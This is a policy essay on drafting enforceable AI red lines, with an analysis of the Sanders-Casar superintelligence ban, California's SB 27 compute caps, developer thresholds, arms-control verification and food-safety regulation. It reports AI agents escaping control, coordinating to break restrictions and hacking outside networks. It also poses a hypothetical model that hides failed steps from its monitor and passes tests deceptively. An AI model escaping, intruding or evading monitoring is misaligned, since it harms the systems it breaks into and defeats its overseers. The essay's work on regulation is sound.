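A few catastrophic uses have identifiable users. The campaign behind the Global Call suggests a ban on delegating the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI, and in November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. This red line is fairly clear and would forbid almost nothing useful. But neither government is likely to let the other inspect its command systems, so a breach might go undetected until after a missile launch.

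### Forbidden behaviour

The Beijing statement, whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, has five red lines, covering self-copying and self-improvement, power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. Some of the wording limits what a system does, and some limits what it could do. For example, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The cyberattack line is about capability, because it says no system should "be able to" carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack by itself, so a system could breach it without attacking anyone.

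An inspector can look for evidence of what an AI system has done. If an agent copies its own weights to an outside server, the transfer should appear in the developer's logs, and two inspectors would probably agree about what happened. They would have more trouble agreeing on whether an agent had "unduly" increased its power. An agent that asks for more computing time to finish a job has slightly increased its power, but the statement does not specify when such requests become excessive.

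The red line on self-improvement forbids any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", but a developer could satisfy that wording by having an engineer approve whatever the system proposed.

Dangerous behaviour may also appear many times on a small scale before it causes a disaster. OpenAI had several such episodes in 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents getting onto the internet on their own and coordinating to break their restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Experimental OpenAI models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other systems that summer, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*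 (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which models gained access to outside networks or the company lost control of them.

Suppose the law had forbidden developers to let their AI enter an outside computer without permission. Inspectors could have agreed that the Hugging Face break-in violated it, and could have traced the break-in to OpenAI. The law would have banned hardly any safe activity, since security testers normally get permission first. Its weakness is that violations may be detected too late. If detection takes two weeks, the regulator can still respond to an intrusion that does little damage, but it can't prevent the harm from one that disables a hospital network in an afternoon.

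Such a rule would also punish a developer for something nobody at the company chose to do. Laws often allow this, and a factory can be liable for an accidental spill, for example. But extreme penalties are hard to use when the harm was unintended. A government that had promised to close any developer after a single escape would have had to close OpenAI or abandon the promise.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the suit claims that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing. The state therefore has to argue that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, whereas under a rule against break-ins it would only have had to show that a model broke in.

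### Capabilities and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would write a capability limit into law. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. A person who tried could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty".

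Two inspectors would probably disagree about whether some existing models already meet the definition. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to be artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. A prosecutor might treat that as close to an admission that Astra meets the definition. OpenAI's lawyers could respond by listing tasks that people still do better, and the bill's summary does not specify how many tasks count as a broad range.

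The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an analysis in a libertarian magazine, explains that the bill defines this as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six such characteristics. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

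Reason objects that the sponsors' own press release says current models can automate research to build smarter AI. The release also says they can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait listed in the bill. By the sponsors' account, then, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading developers already have. Casar most wants to address the danger of "recursive self-improvement", but the bill uses the phrase only once and doesn't define it.

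The word "greatly" would be hard to apply in court. METR estimated a far smaller speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement than staff reported in their own work, so a verdict could depend on which measure the court chose. As Reason points out, "automate" avoids that problem because it does not depend on a rate. But it raises another, because a program that automates one routine step of AI research has arguably automated part of the process, and researchers have used such programs for years.

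Reason also criticises the criminal penalties for covering reckless as well as intentional violations. With definitions this loose, an engineer could risk prison for misjudging what a model can do. A supporter of the bill could fairly reply that limiting the law to intentional violations would reward developers for not testing their models.

Other critics focus on the harm the ban could do. The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Marcus (2026) also opposes the ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which is more surprising because he has long criticized the AI industry, wants a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause. He considers a permanent ban by one country too broad. He also calls the bill naive about how hard AI is to benchmark, and fears that this would let authoritarians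 manipulate the rules.

The sponsors are worried about today's models, which is a reasonable answer to the objection that the bill covers them. Their press release cites recent cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked other companies' systems. The bill's general pause would end once a new federal agency had written rules, though the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The agency could also supervise the removal of a dangerous capability, so a model with a listed trait might not have to be destroyed.

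None of this makes the definitions clearer. Someone who thinks current AI is too dangerous can defend a broad ban, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the ban covered a particular system. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which might also attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the original bill, so the narrower ban still needs its own wording.

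Marcus prefers a formula from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Under it, developers could build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. This would give companies a standard to work towards, and lifting the restriction would not need an act of Congress. But "high assurance" is no easier to measure than "greatly accelerate". The main change is that any doubt would count against the developer rather than the public.

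### Computing power and SB 27

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, with Bonta as a sponsor. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker says the bill would apply to the five labs that are moving fastest, though he has not named them.

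California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Mowshowitz adds that the bill could lead to minimum spending on safety, and potentially to absolute limits on how far capabilities advance. These would still be bright lines even though they could change, because only an official, not the developer, could change them.

Computing power is easier to check than intelligence. A data centre keeps records of which jobs ran on which chips, and the records exist long before anyone finishes a dangerous model. But it is hard to decide what each job was for. Suppose the law caps self-improvement at 20% of a developer's computing power, and a developer uses 15% on work that is plainly self-improvement. It uses another 8% to teach models to find errors in their own code, which makes them more reliable and also better at AI research. If that 8% counts as self-improvement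 rather than safety, the total is 23%, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the developer had broken the law.

A developer well below a cap can at least make small errors of this kind without breaching it. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that California's new package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Under a complete moratorium, one misclassified project would be enough for a breach.

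A cap on a share also limits less than it may seem to. The amount of self-improvement research that a developer can do is roughly

s × C × e

where s is the share of its computing power that it spends on this research, C is its total computing power, and e is how much research it gets from each unit. Suppose C trebles in a year while better methods double e. The developer can then do six times as much research without changing s. To hold the amount of research steady, the state would have to cut the cap from 20% to about 3.3%. This is a good reason for adjusting the cap often, and perhaps for limiting the total as well.

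The waiting period is simpler to enforce because it depends mainly on dates. Developers update models continually, so inspectors would need a definition of a new model. They could then compare the date of a model's first test with the date of its first internal use.

Whether the state could act in time depends on the procedure. A breach that occurred just after one monthly report might not appear until the next, and evaluators would then have to verify it. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the emergency office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before it imposed a limit. These steps protect developers from arbitrary decisions but could take months. That delay is probably tolerable for a limit on the pace of research, but it would not be if a model had escaped.

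The bill's supporters mostly argue that it is urgent. Becker says competition is driving "nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks". Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He thinks self-improving AI could now be less than a year away. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports the bill based on what he has heard of it, while the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon has mixed feelings, mainly because of the caps on shares of computing power. The cost of the independent evaluators is still unknown.

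### Thresholds that developers drafted themselves

Legislators could start with wording from the developers' own frameworks. Sanders's office quotes three promises from them. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely and safeguards were not in place. In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the models outpaced its safeguards. The bill's sponsors say it "holds these frontier labs to their words".

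Turning these thresholds into law would take more than copying them. Kasirzadeh warned in 2024 that Anthropic's first policy could make the standard a "moving target" because it left its highest danger levels undefined, whereas the biosafety levels on which it was loosely modelled stop at four. Kasirzadeh was also concerned that nobody would be held to account if a developer placed a dangerous model at too low a level, and suggested tying a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its classifications.

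Two thresholds have since been tested in practice. One is Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, based on expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Including expectations means the threshold can be met earlier, possibly before the dangerous model exists. It also makes the threshold harder for anyone else to apply, because an inspector can check a measurement against data but can only judge whether a forecast is reasonable. If Anthropic had expected slower progress, an outsider would have struggled to prove that it had met the threshold.

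Anthropic had to change very little once it met the threshold. It had removed its promise to pause from its policy in February, so it was free to carry on. It had released a new top model, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before the filing, and kept it on sale.

OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI gave that rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied outside evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026), which reported that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.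 The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still says the result supports OpenAI's rating. A developer and a government body, using different evidence, therefore agreed that a model had crossed a capability line. Critics of capability limits might have expected less agreement, though it is easier to agree when a model succeeds every time than when it succeeds in one run out of five.

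Both models stayed on the market. This does not necessarily break OpenAI's promise, which was to halt unless safeguards were in place. The threshold therefore depends on whether the model has the dangerous capability, which outsiders can now test with some success, and on whether the safeguards are good enough, which OpenAI decides itself. If a legislature copied the threshold word for word, enforcing it would depend on a judgement about the developer's process rather than on a bright line.

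Timing would also be a problem, because the institute published its results almost three months after OpenAI released Astra. A legal limit on this capability would require running the test before release, or preferably before employees began using the model. It would also need a rule for what happens if the model passes. No outside body had the power to block a model under either company's threshold.

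### What arms control managed to check

Arms-control negotiators have faced similar choices about what to limit. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them under each other's inspection, and each had stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Because the treaty allowed none of these missiles, finding one was enough to prove a breach.

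The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was much less effective. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory that makes vaccines may grow the same microbes as one that makes weapons, so an inspector would have to judge what they are for, but the convention set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Talks on adding a system of checks collapsed in 2001.

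Even the missile treaty became harder to enforce when the two sides disagreed about a missile's capability. From 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres. Russia insisted that the missile's range was shorter, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

Inspectors could count the chips used to train frontier models, as they can count missiles but not microbes, because the chips fill large buildings and use enormous amounts of electricity. They could check a limit on the chips' total use in much the same way. SB 27's main cap would be harder to check because it depends on what the chips are doing and why.

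## Combining hard limits with process-based rules

A legislature can combine a limit like the one in SB 27 with safety frameworks like those in SB 53. US meat regulators have used both kinds of rule together since 1996, although a court soon made their limit largely unenforceable.

### Salmonella limits and the Supreme Beef case

US rules issued in 1996 required meat and poultry plants to write HACCP plans, in which each plant identifies and controls its own hazards. The rules also set limits on Salmonella in raw products. FSIS, the inspection service of the US Agriculture Department, wrote that plants would have to meet the limits "to verify that their HACCP systems are effective". With these limits, inspectors could check a plant by counting contaminated samples even if they could not tell whether its plan was scientifically sound.

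FSIS based each Salmonella limit on how common the bacteria already were in that product nationwide, so it did not need to work out how much was safe. For ground beef, the limit was 7.5% of samples. If a plant failed three sets of tests in a row, FSIS would treat its plan as inadequate and withdraw its inspectors. Plants cannot legally sell uninspected meat, so this would have shut the plant down.

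Giving plants three chances protected them from bad luck. If a plant that deserved to pass had a 20% chance of failing any one set, it would fail three in a row less than 1% of the time. But the procedure was slow. Supreme Beef, a Texas meat-grinding company, had Salmonella in 47% of samples in its first set and 20.8% in its second. It was about to fail a third time when FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors in October 1999, almost a year after testing began.

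The company sued and won. The department had relied on a law about meat that insanitary conditions might have "rendered injurious to health". In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001), the appeals court took "rendered" to mean that the harmful change had to happen inside the plant. Supreme Beef said its Salmonella had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought. FSIS tested only the finished meat, so it could not use the results to tell a dirty plant from a clean one with contaminated supplies.

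The department kept testing and planned to review a plant's whole safety system after two failures, according to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*. But GAO's *Food Safety* (2025), a report from Congress's audit agency, confirms that FSIS cannot withdraw inspectors solely because a plant fails the Salmonella standard. An earlier GAO review, quoted in Food Poisoning Bulletin, found that some poultry plants had repeatedly missed the standards in 2016 and 2017 and were still operating. A failed test now leads to a closer look at the plant's process, which requires the difficult judgement that the limit was supposed to make less important.

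The limits also measured the wrong thing. FSIS credits the 1996 rules with improvements such as a 56% fall in Salmonella on chicken carcasses, National Law Review reports. But according to GAO, FSIS had concluded by 2024 that its current poultry standards had no observable effect on human illness. Under those standards, a trace of a mild strain counts the same as heavy contamination with a dangerous one.

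In August 2024, FSIS proposed banning the sale of some raw poultry based on the amount and type of Salmonella in it. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* gives the proposed limit as ten colony-forming units (a count of living bacteria) per gram. FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025 (FSIS, 2025). Super's *FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella Framework* (2025) reports that the agency's legal authority to set such limits had been among the most disputed issues. The agency's latest step is a voluntary pilot, described in The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026). Plants in the pilot can measure Salmonella throughout their operations or add proven controls to their plans, and may ask to take fewer samples.

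FSIS has had more power over another microbe, E. coli O157:H7. In 1994, after an outbreak, it declared that any raw ground beef containing these bacteria was adulterated. A plant cannot sell such beef, no matter how good its plan is or where the bacteria came from.

Companies could use Supreme Beef's argument against an AI law too, because many of them build on models that others have released. If a limit covered only dangers that a company created itself, the company could reply that the dangerous ability was already in the model it started from. A limit on the finished model, wherever its dangerous abilities came from, would avoid that dispute.

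### What a second check adds

In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed AI releases, 20 of them dangerous, a process review let eight dangerous models through and a crude limit let two through. Suppose developers had to pass both, and the two checks failed independently. The expected number of dangerous models released would be

20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8

The two checks would also block about 116 safe releases, compared with 98 under the limit alone. Adding the process review is therefore worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 15 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

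It is optimistic to assume that the process review and the hard limit will fail independently, as it was for an AI developer's layers of safeguards. If both rely on the same tests, a model that performs deceptively well on those tests will probably pass both, and the second check will mostly add delay.

Three designs for AI combine limits and process in different ways.

| Design | Who sets the limit? | Who has the burden of proof? | What must the regulator know? |
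|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion beneath a cap | Legislature or agency | Regulator, who must show that the developer crossed the cap or neglected its duties below it | Roughly where the danger becomes unacceptable, and how far development has gone |
| Approval of a safety case | Regulator, by deciding how much risk is acceptable | Developer, who must show that the system is acceptably safe | Enough to find the faults in the developer's argument |
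| Principles that harden into rules | Mostly the developer at first, and the regulator later | Regulator, who must show inadequate practices at first and a breach of a specific rule later | Enough to judge practices now and write rules later |

### Discretion beneath a public cap

California would have a version of the first design if it passed SB 27 and kept SB 53. Developers would manage their own risks under their frameworks, but only within limits the state set. In formal models of delegation, this arrangement is the better choice when a firm knows more than the regulator but always wants to go further than the regulator does.

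The regulator needs to see how far development has gone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor would learn this without seeing what the chip was computing. A government could withhold advanced chips from companies that refused to take part.

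A cap on training compute would need frequent revision. Belfield estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations and thinks a run 10,000 times larger is possible by 2030. If growth were steady from GPT-4's release in 2023, the largest runs would reach a cap set at ten times the current largest in about 21 months. The state would then have to hold back every leading developer or raise the cap, and it would face heavy lobbying to raise it. The duties on models below the cap would still matter because small models can be dangerous too.

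### Approval on the strength of a safety case

Under the second design, a developer may not proceed until the regulator accepts its safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. This approval requirement is a hard limit, but the regulator's decision depends largely on the developer's own analysis.

Belfield would introduce approval gradually. Developers would first tell the government about planned training runs above a compute threshold. Later they would submit a safety case before training, covering the model's expected abilities, their security and their testing plans. Eventually they might need permission to start, as they would for a rocket launch or some high-risk biological experiments. Regulators would make a second decision before release, when they could use independent tests to approve the model or demand stronger safeguards. The compute threshold would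 only determine who had to apply, so crossing it would not be a breach.

Putting the burden of proof on developers helps a regulator that is unsure about a model, but not one wrongly convinced that the model is safe, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. Schuett and colleagues think regulators should eventually be able to judge safety cases without outside help, and suggest that some might work permanently in developers' offices.

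The idea of requiring approval for AI often comes from drug regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that the FDA combines compulsory testing with the power to refuse a product. The threat of refusal leads companies to test more than they would without it. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they have good reason to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. The same probably applies to AI developers, who depend heavily on their latest models.

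Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the other conditions for approval apply to AI. The first is that the regulator can measure the risk. Drug trials are often large enough to estimate how common known harms are. AI testers can try to provoke bad behaviour, but they tend to test for what they have already imagined. Banking supervisors had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

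The regulator must also be able to observe what firms do. The FDA learns about drug trials at about the same time as the company. Even so, five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 promises to do follow-up studies. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and there is no comparable workforce for AI.

A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, but it is harder to say what an AI regulator would be approving, because a customer can retrain a model or give it new tools after approval, and this may change the risk. Thieves could also copy and use an unreleased model, whereas an abandoned drug can usually sit safely on a shelf. Approval at release may therefore come too late, which supports making a decision before training, as Belfield proposes.

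Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems are insoluble. The cost of frontier training limits the number of developers, and the computing power they use makes large projects easier to detect. METR's later work inside Anthropic showed that outsiders can observe a lot once they have access. Measuring the risk is still the harder problem. The UK institute's cyber tests show that evaluators can measure some dangerous abilities, but they do not help with a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

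### Principles that harden into rules

The third design is for regulators who cannot write good rules yet but are expected to learn. Schuett and colleagues would add detail to their broad principles "as best practices emerge and regulators build up capacity". As an intermediate step, regulators might require a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, but let the developer choose the method. Some requirements could be fairly specific from the start, such as giving outside researchers access to models.

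They do not say who would decide when to harden a rule, or on what evidence. A developer can always argue that best practice is still immature, and a regulator with a small budget may never build the capacity it needs.

Regulators in other fields have tightened their rules, but often only after people were hurt. The US drug law of 1906 let the government remove bad medicines from sale but did not require approval before they were sold. Review before sale began in the 1930s, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and manufacturers had to prove that their drugs worked from 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Carpenter and Ezell also credit advances in pharmacology and statistics, without which regulators could not have judged the evidence.

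Meat regulation has followed a similar pattern. GAO found that FSIS generally writes new standards after widespread outbreaks or when an outside body directs it to. Breaded stuffed chicken was linked to 14 Salmonella outbreaks between 1998 and 2021, and FSIS declared certain levels of Salmonella in the product illegal in 2024. FSIS has not changed the limit for ground beef since 1996, although it has said it reviews its standards at least every five years.

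Rules can become stricter without a disaster at home. European drug regulators used to demand less evidence than the FDA but moved towards its approach, and many observers now consider them stricter. Rules can also become less specific over time. According to Schuett and colleagues, US nuclear regulators modified their original concrete rules in favour of broader principles.

An AI law would need a trigger other than a disaster, because the first disaster could be catastrophic. In 1984, Congress used a deadline as the trigger for hazardous waste. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards by May 1990, and it banned companies from putting any listed waste that still had no standard in landfills after that. The agency issued the last group of standards in the month of the deadline. A similar AI law could impose a strict temporary limit if the regulator missed its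 deadline. Delay would then hurt developers, but the regulator might rush out a weak rule to avoid the temporary limit.

### One model release under three kinds of law

Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model that can "reliably" take over a well-defended test network. In the company's tests, a new model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts, so the company decides it may release the model. Government testers with better tools get the model to succeed in 12 of 20. While looking for unfamiliar risks, as the law requires, the company's staff also find that the model sometimes hides its failed steps from the software that monitors it.

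The first law makes the developer follow its own framework, which requires it to fix any new problem its staff find. The second sets only a limit, forbidding release if the model takes over the network in more than 5 of 20 attempts run by the government. The third includes both the framework requirement and the limit.

| | Process rule alone | Limit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to take over networks | Release goes ahead | Release stopped | Release stopped |
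| Hiding failed steps | Release delayed for repairs | Release goes ahead | Release delayed for repairs |
| A flaw that nobody has looked for | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |
| A version only for hospitals' security teams | Release goes ahead | Release stopped | Release stopped |

Under the process rule, the state could act on the hacking ability only if the company had skipped a promised test or misreported the result. An official reviewing a safety case might have asked why the company used such weak tools, but might also have accepted 2 in 20 as reassuring. With only the hard limit, the developer might still look for hidden behaviour, but no law would require it to. The version for hospitals might do more good than harm, but allowing it would require an exemption from the limit.

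Whether the combined law works still depends on how it treats repeated tests. Suppose the developer retrains the model until its true success rate is 30%, which should be too high to pass. By chance, the model would succeed in five or fewer of 20 attempts, and so pass, about 42% of the time. If the developer could submit it three times and needed only one pass, its chance of passing would rise to about 80%. Three chances protected meat plants from failing through bad luck, but here they would mostly help a dangerous model pass.
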